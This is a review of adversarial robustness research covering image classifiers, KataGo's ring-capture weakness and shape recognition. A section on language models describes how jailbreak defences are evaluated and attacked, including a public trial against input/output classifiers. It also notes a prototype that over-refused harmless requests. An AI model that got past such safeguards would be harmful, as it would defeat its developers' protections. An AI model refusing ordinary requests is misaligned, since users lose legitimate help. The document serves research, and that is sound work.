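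With the earlier numbers (10,000 weak features with an average of 0.03 each), a classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack, but an $L_1$ attack with a budget of 2 reduces its accuracy to zero. The same $L_1$ attack barely affects a classifier that adds up the weak features, because it shifts a typical total of 300 by only 2, but the $L_\infty$ attack defeats that classifier. Tramèr and Boneh proved that there is a nearly identical conflict between pixel changes and rotations. A rotation can move the reliable feature to another position and hide it among the weak ones, which may be why pixel training did such harm on MNIST.

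The conflict is milder on photographs. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them against 32 attacks of five types: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, $L_1$, changes to the values that JPEG compression stores, and elastic distortions, which stretch the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong elastic distortions improved accuracy on them but lowered it on the other four types. Compared with training against $L_\infty$ attacks, training against $L_2$ attacks gave slightly less protection against $L_\infty$ attacks but more against every other type.

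These comparisons depend heavily on the budgets, since an attack looks powerful if the evaluator allows it unusually large changes. Kang and colleagues therefore tested each type of attack over a range of budgets, from those that barely affect training to those that greatly reduce accuracy or confuse people. They drew only conclusions that held across the range.

A defender can also train on several types of attack at once. Tramèr and Boneh first trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of two types. The $L_\infty$ specialist scored 71.0% against $L_\infty$ attacks of 4/255, and the $L_1$ specialist scored 66.2% against $L_1$ attacks. The researchers then trained one network on whichever attack did more damage to each image. Against an attacker who could choose either type, this network scored 61.1%, compared with 16.4% for the $L_\infty$ specialist. Its score was about five points below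 the 66.2% that would have been possible if defending against one type did not conflict with defending against the other.

The result was much worse on MNIST, where a network trained against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together kept only about 50% accuracy, although networks trained against a single type do well against that type. Part of the reason is gradient masking. The network learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold, which stops $L_\infty$ attacks on the blank background. An $L_1$ or $L_2$ attack can push a few pixels over the threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it, so the attacks used in training missed these errors, which gradient-free attacks found easily.

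Training against every listed type of attack is still not enough if an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the budget on rotation and shifting and the rest on pixel changes. This reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained on both types from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of an equivalent MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. The computation needed for this training also grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

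### Training against a perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to replace the list with a single set containing every change that people cannot see. Nobody has a formula for human perception, so they approximated it with a neural network. Let $\phi(x)$ be the internal values that an image $x$ produces in all the network's layers, suitably rescaled. The distance between two images, known as LPIPS, is

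$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm ball of ordinary adversarial training with the limit $d(\tilde{x}, x) \le \epsilon$, where $d$ is the LPIPS distance between the altered image $\tilde{x}$ and the original $x$. Warped, recoloured and noisy pictures may look equally altered to a person but lie at very different pixel distances from the original. A pixel ball large enough to contain them all would be far too large to train on. LPIPS gives them similar distances, so one moderate $\epsilon$ covers them.

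Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement by showing crowdworkers an original and an altered image for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the distance computed by an ordinary AlexNet.

The table gives the accuracy of adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes. For comparison, an ordinary network labelled 89.1% of the unaltered images correctly, but only 2.4% after recolouring and none after any of the other attacks. "All five" counts an image only if the network withstands all five attacks in the preceding columns. The last column gives accuracy against an attack that searches directly within the perceptual limit.

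| Training | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| $L_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training generalised to unseen attacks. It more than doubled the best previous score against all five attacks together without training on any of them. The gain came from the warping and recolouring attacks, and the $L_2$ network did slightly better on the other three. On CIFAR-10, a perceptually trained network scored 27.8% against four attacks together. A network trained on the strongest of those four for each image scored 21.4% and took four times as long to train, but its clean accuracy was higher, at 84.0% compared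 with 71.6%.

The 2.4% in the last column means that the wider set still contains a successful attack on nearly every image, including most of those that withstood all five familiar attacks. The set also leaves out changes that people notice but ignore, such as a bright sticker next to the object.

### A benchmark with 180 attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so they compared each network with a specialist. If $\mathrm{acc}(h, P)$ is the accuracy of network $h$ under attack $P$, and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the accuracy of a small network trained against exactly that attack, the worst-case score is

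$$100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h, P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

The best network scored 3.30. The score is the defended network's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's, so if the specialist gets 60% of the images right, a score of 3.30 means that the defended network gets about 2% right. Each of the 16 networks did worse than random guessing on its worst attack. Average scores were much higher, with a maximum of 67.76. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to resist, and no network scored above 38.48 on elastic distortions.

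The minimum over 180 attacks is a severe measure because one attack type at one strength can determine it. It is still the relevant measure when the attacker can choose which attack to use.

More data and larger networks have produced most of the progress inside the norm ball, but they did little to improve the worst-case score here. Dai and colleagues trained more networks with the perceptual method. Adding a million generated images raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training also raised the average, but it lowered the worst-case score because the networks became less resistant to elastic distortions. The smaller networks in the comparison generally scored higher than the larger ones.

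*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai et al., 2024) responds to these results by proposing another change to the problem. It argues that no single network is likely to withstand every future attack, so a defence should include a way to update the network quickly. A resilient defence must stay accurate on unaltered images and known attacks, and partly resist a new attack when it first appears. It must then resist both the new attack and the old ones within a fixed time. This is a sensible goal for a deployed system whose operators notice attacks, but it relies on retraining after each new failure and no longer requires a network that generalises to future attacks.

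### Which attackers the tests represent

All these tests start from a randomly chosen image, which the attacker alters. Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack a real system under such rules. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to preserve the content but can crop or reframe the video, since the viewers will not mind. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything.

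Gilmer et al. (2018) found no convincing real case for the strictest rule, which requires that nobody can tell the altered input from the original. Papers on defences often mentioned a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. But an attacker could knock the sign over with less effort and no knowledge of machine learning, and the car must cope with fallen signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its norm ball, under a looser rule. They reduced its accuracy to zero by changing only background pixels. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused a misclassification, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

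They concluded that a defence which lowers clean accuracy should count as less secure unless its designers can say which attackers it will face. Goodfellow, one of the authors, dissented from part of this in the paper itself. What matters, in Goodfellow's view, is how often a deployed system will meet an attacker. Suppose a defence costs $c$ points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $r$ points on attacked ones. It reduces the total number of errors if the share $q$ of attacked inputs satisfies

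$$q > \frac{c}{c + r}$$

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks by 7.9 percentage points and raised their robust accuracy from about zero to 45.8%. It therefore improves overall accuracy if more than about 15% of inputs are attacked in the way the training assumed. Few systems face so many attacks, although a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

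The other reply to the critique is that the norm ball was meant as an easily scored problem for basic research, not as a model of an attacker. This is a good reason to study it, but it does not support the security claims that many of the papers made.

In September 2018 Tom Brown and others, including Goodfellow and Carlini, proposed a contest called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, which set no limit on how far an attack could move from an original image. Laidlaw and colleagues describe its threat model as including any input that a classifier and people label differently. Defenders had to submit a classifier that could tell birds from bicycles and was allowed to abstain when unsure. Attackers could submit any picture that unambiguously showed one or the other, and a single confident mistake would defeat the defence. These rules come much closer to what people mean by robustness, but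 someone has to look at every winning picture to confirm what it shows. Five years later, MultiRobustBench still used a fixed list of attacks that a computer can run without human help.

### Language models and the missing limit

Researchers have no equivalent of the norm ball for language models. Javier Rando and others explain why in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (the title of the 2026 version). An image classifier's correct answer depends on the input, so replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog is not an attack, and the rules have to keep the attacked picture close to the original. Developers of a language model want it never to produce certain outputs, such as instructions for building a weapon, whatever the input. Any text is therefore a legitimate attack attempt, and there is no original to stay close to.

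Rando and co-authors argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Success is harder to define because a program can check whether a classifier's output is "dog", but "harmful" has no formal meaning, and even people struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. The definition of unlearning, the removal of something from a trained model, has also loosened. It once meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example, and exact methods exist for that. Researchers now want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge of bioweapons, while keeping related knowledge of biology.

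The problems are harder to solve because text consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker cannot adjust it by a tiny amount in the direction of a gradient. Automated searches are therefore weak, and in the work the paper reviews, people still found worse failures by hand than programs did. This also limits defenders, because adversarial training needs a strong automatic attack inside the training loop. Without one, developers can train only on attacks they already know. The measured success rate of attacks on text is also a less reliable guide to the worst case than robust accuracy is for images.

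Evaluators usually use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. If a defence filters outputs with a model similar to the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score and still miss everything that the judge misses. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so evaluators must also measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

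Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reach a similar conclusion and add that benchmarks mix different questions. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a robustness failure, although certain models do this without any attack because nobody trained them not to. The total score then reflects the developer's choices as well as the model's resistance to attack.

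Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems. A test could cover only the use of slurs, which a program can detect without a judge. Another could use a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would know that a successful input exists, so if an attack failed to find it, they could attribute the failure to the attack. Image researchers can already catch a faulty attack by letting it change the image without limit, but a similar check does not currently work for language models because even unrestricted automated attacks often fail. They also recommend open models, fixed versions and public leaderboards.

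Schwinn and colleagues and Rando and co-authors are in effect asking for a language-model equivalent of the norm ball, the formal limit on how much an attack may change an image. The norm ball gave researchers a common measure, which they used to expose dozens of false claims and track steady improvement. It also led to networks that fail when an image is tilted. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite simple colour changes that defeat norm-ball defences. Rando and co-authors accept it too. They think work on a real danger can be valuable without a precise definition, but that scientific understanding needs narrow, formal problems. They argue that if researchers cannot solve those, there is little hope of solving broader ones.

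The strongest evidence of progress comes from a defence that the two papers mention only briefly. In early 2025, Mrinank Sharma and others at Anthropic described classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. They counted the defence as broken only if a single strategy obtained answers to all ten of a fixed set of forbidden questions. Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype and none succeeded, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public trial that February, four participants got through all eight stages.

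Schwinn and colleagues see such screening as an advantage that image research lacked, because a long answer gives a filter more to check than a one-word label does. Rando and co-authors grant that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they see hardly any improvement in worst-case security. The results of the public trial fit this distinction, since most participants failed but a few succeeded. Rando and co-authors also warn that outsiders have difficulty testing defences with many hidden layers. The trial was informative largely because its organisers had fixed the questions and the standard of success beforehand.

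## Go programs beaten by trained opponents

The board game Go sets exact limits on an attacker, which research on language models lacks. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. An attacker may play any legal move and succeeds by winning, so researchers don't need a pixel distance to limit the attack or a judge to decide whether it worked. The best programs also play far better than any person. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) therefore regard Go as an especially favourable setting for robustness.

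### Self-play and search

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search uses these numbers to explore likely continuations one position at a time, and each step is called a visit. More visits per move make the program stronger. In training, KataGo plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game. As the network improves, the search finds better moves for it to learn from.

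This process might be expected to remove weaknesses. KataGo's opponent in training is always as strong as KataGo, so any flaw that is easy to exploit should lose games and disappear. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The exploitability of a strategy $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

where $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the average result of an opponent $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is the result that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. But any opponent that reliably wins shows that the exploitability is high, much as a successful attack lowers the upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy.

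In practice, self-play may not converge. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner can switch endlessly between strategies that each beat the previous one. Some researchers had argued that such cycles matter less in games like Go as players get stronger.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required running the network but not seeing its parameters. The program first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

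The first opponent won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this opponent lost all 1,000 test games.

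A new opponent, trained against the patched version, exploited a much more serious weakness. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A human amateur can avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

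This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Giving KataGo more search lowered the opponent's win rate only slowly, to 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the opponent took 2,223 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one V100 graphics processor running for a day). Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later put it at 10%.

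The trained opponent beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the trained opponent. The order of strength is therefore circular, even at a superhuman level.

Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player this weak should almost never beat either program, and its search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs.

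Wins by human players are stronger evidence that the weakness is general. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the opponent's games and learned the method without help from a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, once after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way. The attack must exploit a concept the programs handle badly, the ring, rather than one lucky sequence of moves, because people can learn it from examples and adapt it to new games.

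### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions containing such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original opponent lost all 50 test games against KataGo using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent for another 1,155 GPU-days. It then won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

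Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. Go has no norm ball to define robustness, so they asked whether a program makes losing blunders that a person would not, how much computation an attacker needs, and how quickly extra search corrects the mistakes. The table shows how often newly trained opponents won. The last column gives the computation used to train each opponent, including any earlier opponent it started from, as a percentage of that used to train the program it attacked. A copy of the program would win half its games against the original, so an attacker never needs more than 100% of the program's training computation to reach a 50% win rate.

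| Defence | Opponent's method | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, last opponent of the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
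| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, separately trained opponent | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| Transformer network | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones. It then needs to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake although its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. The gift would gain nothing even without the rule, and a person would not offer the stones. More search protects KataGo better from this attack than from the attack that uses a ring.

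In February 2024 Wu added positions from both of the December attacks to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then found another ring attack, which used a larger, more oblong ring and won more often than the previous one. They trained its opponent from the one that Wang and colleagues had retrained in 2023, which had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train. The additional training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo by then. The December ring attack had needed about 1,100 GPU-days from the same starting point. The comparison is rough because the training schedules differed, but it gives no sign that another five months of training with hand-made positions had increased the compute needed to beat KataGo.

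### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-made positions cover only attacks that people have already seen. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained KataGo and its opponent in turn. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest opponent stopped improving, then trained the opponent to beat the new version. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the opponent and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. This approximates the min–max objective used for images, with whole games in place of altered pixels.

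Resistance to known attacks improved greatly. Each new version soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the opponent it had trained against, and it also beat earlier opponents. But new versions rarely won every game, even though these opponents play badly. The last opponent in the series, which the final version had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

To imitate an outside attacker, Tseng and colleagues also trained an opponent that had never played the intermediate versions. They started from an early stage of the original opponent's training, before it had learned to use the ring, but the new opponent still learned a ring attack. According to the project page *Iterated adversarial training*, it first induces KataGo to form bamboo joints, which are pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. These shapes are usually efficient and strongly connected,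 but here they become part of a ring. KataGo eventually fills the last empty point next to its own stones, a mistake that an amateur can easily avoid.

The effect of retraining on the compute needed to beat KataGo depended on how much the program searched. At 256 visits, the new opponent was winning over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original opponent had needed to learn to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, retraining made KataGo substantially harder to beat. The new opponent won only 4% of games after 1,401 GPU-days and had stopped improving. The last opponent of the series did much better at that setting, but it had taken 7,337 GPU-days in total to train, more than three times as many as the original opponent.

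KataGo shows little sign of having learned the general concept. All the opponents in the series used rings, which differed in size, position and the small group inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against every variant equally easily, but KataGo had to learn the variants largely one at a time. The retraining also seems to have weakened its ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of games against the final retrained version. Go itself has no built-in conflict between strength and robustness, since perfect play would have both.

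### Would more attacks be enough?

The experiment ran only nine rounds, and each new Go opponent takes a long training run of its own. Adversarial training for images, by contrast, attacks the current network at every training step. The experiment therefore only coarsely approximated the min–max objective, and its failure does not show that a finer approximation would fail. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a faster way of finding attacks would allow many more rounds.

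The rounds also lacked variety. Each opponent started from the previous one, so it could win by slightly modifying an existing method. Even a much larger collection of attacks might leave gaps if KataGo generalises poorly between variants. If, for example, rings differed in five independent respects with four possibilities each, there would be 1,024 combinations, and a program that had to meet every one would need far more than nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose a second line of work, on training methods that generalise from a few attacks to others of the same kind.

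*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a discussion on LessWrong, considers two possibilities. KataGo may have almost the right concepts, with one or two bugs that more training could remove, or it may have so many misjudgements that a new opponent can always find another. Attacks take more resources when KataGo uses more search, which fits the first possibility. The gift attack and the repeated success of new rings fit the second better. They are the stronger evidence so far because they come from adaptive attacks.

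Other training methods might find such weaknesses without a separate attacker. Some train against a population of strategies. Another aims directly for a strategy no opponent can exploit, and it has worked well in the board game Stratego. Tseng and colleagues recommend these methods but did not test them in Go. They also suggest letting a program keep learning while attackers probe it, which would drop the assumption that the attacker faces a fixed target.

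### A different kind of network

Wu had suggested that the cause might be KataGo's use of a convolutional network. The network's small filters might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large groups. For example, if each point added up signs of safety passed on by its neighbours, a signal could travel around a ring-shaped group and be counted more than once.

A transformer can compare distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained ring opponent still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Training this opponent took 467% as much computation as training the transformer. That figure looks high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and because it includes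 the opponent's original training as well as the retraining, which took about 410 GPU-days. Even before retraining, when it had never played a transformer, the opponent won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

The weakness can therefore occur without convolution, although a larger transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against an opponent that chooses moves the same way, and so may never explore the positions that expose the weakness.

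A network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers looked more promising in 2025. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested it on 24 openings that already contained a ring. It lost 23.9% of games to the original ring opponent, compared with 70.4% for a purely convolutional network. But nobody trained a new opponent against the mixed network, and KataGo's history shows that success against an old opponent proves little. Both networks had learned from a million human games, so the convolutional network's losses also suggest that networks can acquire the weakness without self-play. Rings may be too rare in both human and self-play games for networks to learn to handle them.

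According to the update log of KataGo's public training project, the first KataGo release to support transformers came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. The developers describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all the earlier ones. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against newly trained opponents. Their high ratings do not show how they would fare in such a test, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks, and those games seldom produce the positions that a trained opponent seeks out.

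## Recognising objects by their shape

Image classifiers may rely on local rules, as KataGo's developer suspected its network did. Such a classifier would identify an object from patches of its surface and short pieces of its edge, without using the overall outline. People rely heavily on outlines and can name a cat or a car from its shadow. Tests of this difference have become stricter since 2018, and researchers have since found networks that do much better on several of them.

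### Shape against texture

Early results suggested that networks use shape much as people do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, found that networks trained on ordinary photographs became sensitive to tiny variations in shape. The networks also accounted for people's judgements of shape on several test sets where older models had mostly failed. But a cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together in photographs, so a network could learn to recognise cats from either.

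In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture by using style transfer to give a picture of one object the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave the cat picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its next guesses were an indri and a black swan. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture of such images, the share that matched the shape, known as the shape bias, was about 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50.

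A network can do well on ImageNet without learning the outlines of objects. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNet, a network that examines small patches of a photograph and adds up the evidence from them, ignoring their positions. With patches 33 pixels wide, it put the right class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of the test photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues therefore changed the training data by restyling every ImageNet photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class but shape still did. A ResNet-50 trained only on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was only about 60%, compared with 76% after standard training. Training on ordinary and restyled pictures together kept accuracy close to 75% and reduced the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%. Further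 training on ordinary photographs then raised accuracy slightly above the standard network's.

A later experiment suggests that the improvement on corrupted images did not come from using shape. Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and others (2021) trained networks on pictures that emphasised edges, and shape bias rose but resistance to corruption did not rise with it. They concluded that the variety of styles in the restyled pictures had made networks more robust, and that the higher shape bias was a by-product.

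Much simpler changes also raise shape bias. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith traced part of the preference for texture to random cropping, a routine training step that often leaves only a small piece of an object in the image. When they used larger crops and added some blur, noise and colour distortion, their networks classified images by shape more often than by texture.

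Adversarial training has a similar effect, as one might expect, since it makes networks less sensitive to fine detail. Tianyuan Zhang and Zhanxing Zhu (2019) found that adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on restyled images, but worse on pictures cut into squares and shuffled, which keep their texture but no longer show a whole object. The result on restyled images fits the earlier gain on ImageNet-R.

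Networks trained on far more data, or for another task, have since closed most of the original gap. In 2023 a Google transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on about four billion images, reached a shape bias of 87%. That year Priyank Jaini and others also turned image generators into classifiers by checking which class description best helped the generator reconstruct a picture. One of these generators, Imagen, had a shape bias of 99%, which is higher than people's.

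### From shape preference to the whole outline

A network that relies on shape more than texture can still use only small pieces of the outline. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested for this with silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. They first rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed its overall shape but kept many local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead kept the overall shape and altered the edge at a small scale, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects.

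Scrambled parts leave gaps and odd joins, so Nicholas Baker and James Elder (2022) made a subtler version. They flipped the upper half of an animal's silhouette from left to right and joined it back onto the lower half. The result, which they called a Frankenstein, has a continuous outline and the right parts in the wrong arrangement. People recognised the animals less accurately after this change, but the networks did not. Neither training on restyled pictures nor adding feedback connections like those in the brain made networks sensitive to the arrangement. Baker and Elder suggested that networks would need to learn a wider range of tasks than naming objects.

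These results also cast doubt on shape bias as a measure of how well a network recognises shapes. Suppose one network names the shape in 20% of conflicting images and the texture in 5%, while another names the shape in 60% and the texture in 30%. The first has a shape bias of 80% and the second 67%, although the second recognises three times as many shapes.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes a measure without this defect. Each pair of test images uses the same local pieces, arranged differently to depict two different objects, and a network scores only if it recognises both. BagNet, which ignores arrangement, scores at chance level. Other networks vary widely, and the best are transformers trained on unlabelled or captioned pictures, so at least some recent networks do use the arrangement of parts. The score also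 predicts how well a network resists noise and how much it relies on an object rather than its background.

### Fragmented outlines

People can also recognise an object when most of its outline is missing, because the visual system links separate fragments into a continuous edge. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, compared this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They reduced pictures of everyday objects to fragmented outlines, which contained between 12% and 100% of the fragments that would fit without overlapping. Half of the participants saw short lines that followed the edge, and the other half saw dots, which have no direction. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant then chose one of 12 categories.

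Lonnqvist and colleagues tested the networks in two ways. In one, they matched some networks' usual ImageNet labels to the 12 categories. In the other, they trained a simple classifier on each network's last internal layer, using 120 new fragmented pictures. The table shows accuracies from the curves they fitted to the results for people and for existing networks. Guessing would give 8.3%.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a fitted classifier | Networks using their usual labels |
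|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

Each additional fragment helped people far more than it helped the networks. Most of the networks did about as well as people on complete outlines, so their problem was not with line drawings in general.

The averages combine networks with very different accuracies. Networks trained on more images tended to be more accurate (the correlation was 0.81), and those trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. The type of network mattered little by comparison. Even without a fitted classifier, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles both text and images, did almost as well as people.

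Lonnqvist and colleagues tested whether networks were linking the fragments by subtracting each network's accuracy on dots from its accuracy on lines. Short lines show the direction of an edge, so a system that links fragments should do better with them than with dots. People did, and so did many networks. The advantage was larger in networks trained on more data, with a correlation of 0.59. Among 50 networks also tested on ImageNet-C, those with a larger advantage were more robust to image corruption.

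This evidence for the effect of data is strong at the lower end of the range, where the team trained 514 networks itself. It is weaker at the upper end, where it comes from networks that other groups trained, which differ in more than the number of images. In a later, more cautious account, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), the team reports that all 1,038 networks were far below people on fragmented images, and that the networks' use of line direction seemed independent of their general ability to recognise objects. The two accounts agree about the typical network but differ on how close the best ones came to human performance.

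Training directly on fragments worked with much less data. When Lonnqvist and colleagues added fragmented pictures to ImageNet, a small convolutional network became better at recognising fragmented objects but slightly worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Its shape bias also rose above that of the network trained on restyled pictures, although it had not been trained on conflicts between shape and texture. Training on restyled pictures carried over less well to fragmented objects, and that network's advantage for lines over dots was barely half of people's.

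### Silhouettes and shading

Even networks trained on large datasets recognise plain silhouettes less well than people do. In September 2026 Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and others published a comparison of people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some pictures became black silhouettes, while others showed only a texture such as fur, or many small copies of an object that filled the frame and hid its usual outline. None of the networks reproduced people's pattern of results across all conditions, and every network did worse than people on silhouettes. In one example from Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a network mistook cats for a crossword puzzle.

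A silhouette removes shading as well as texture, and people use shading to judge an object's three-dimensional form. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, measured the effect of removing it. They rendered 100 computer models of objects from 12 directions and covered each with 100 textures from other objects. One set of 120,000 images kept the shading, and a second set of the same size showed only a flat outline filled with texture.

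| | Shape, flat | Shape, shaded | Texture, flat | Texture, shaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 92% | 56% | 58% |
| Average of five networks | 35% | 46% | 27% | 19% |

Cutler and colleagues told people which cue to use, whereas each network gave one answer per image, so the two rows are not strictly comparable. But the difference in instructions can't explain the whole gap, because even if every texture answer on the flat images had counted as correct, the networks would have reached only about 62%.

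Shading raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% when an object faced away from them, but they scored 95% from familiar viewpoints with or without it. The networks gained more from shading on familiar viewpoints (12 points) than on unfamiliar ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks use it as another surface pattern, which helps most when it resembles the training photographs.

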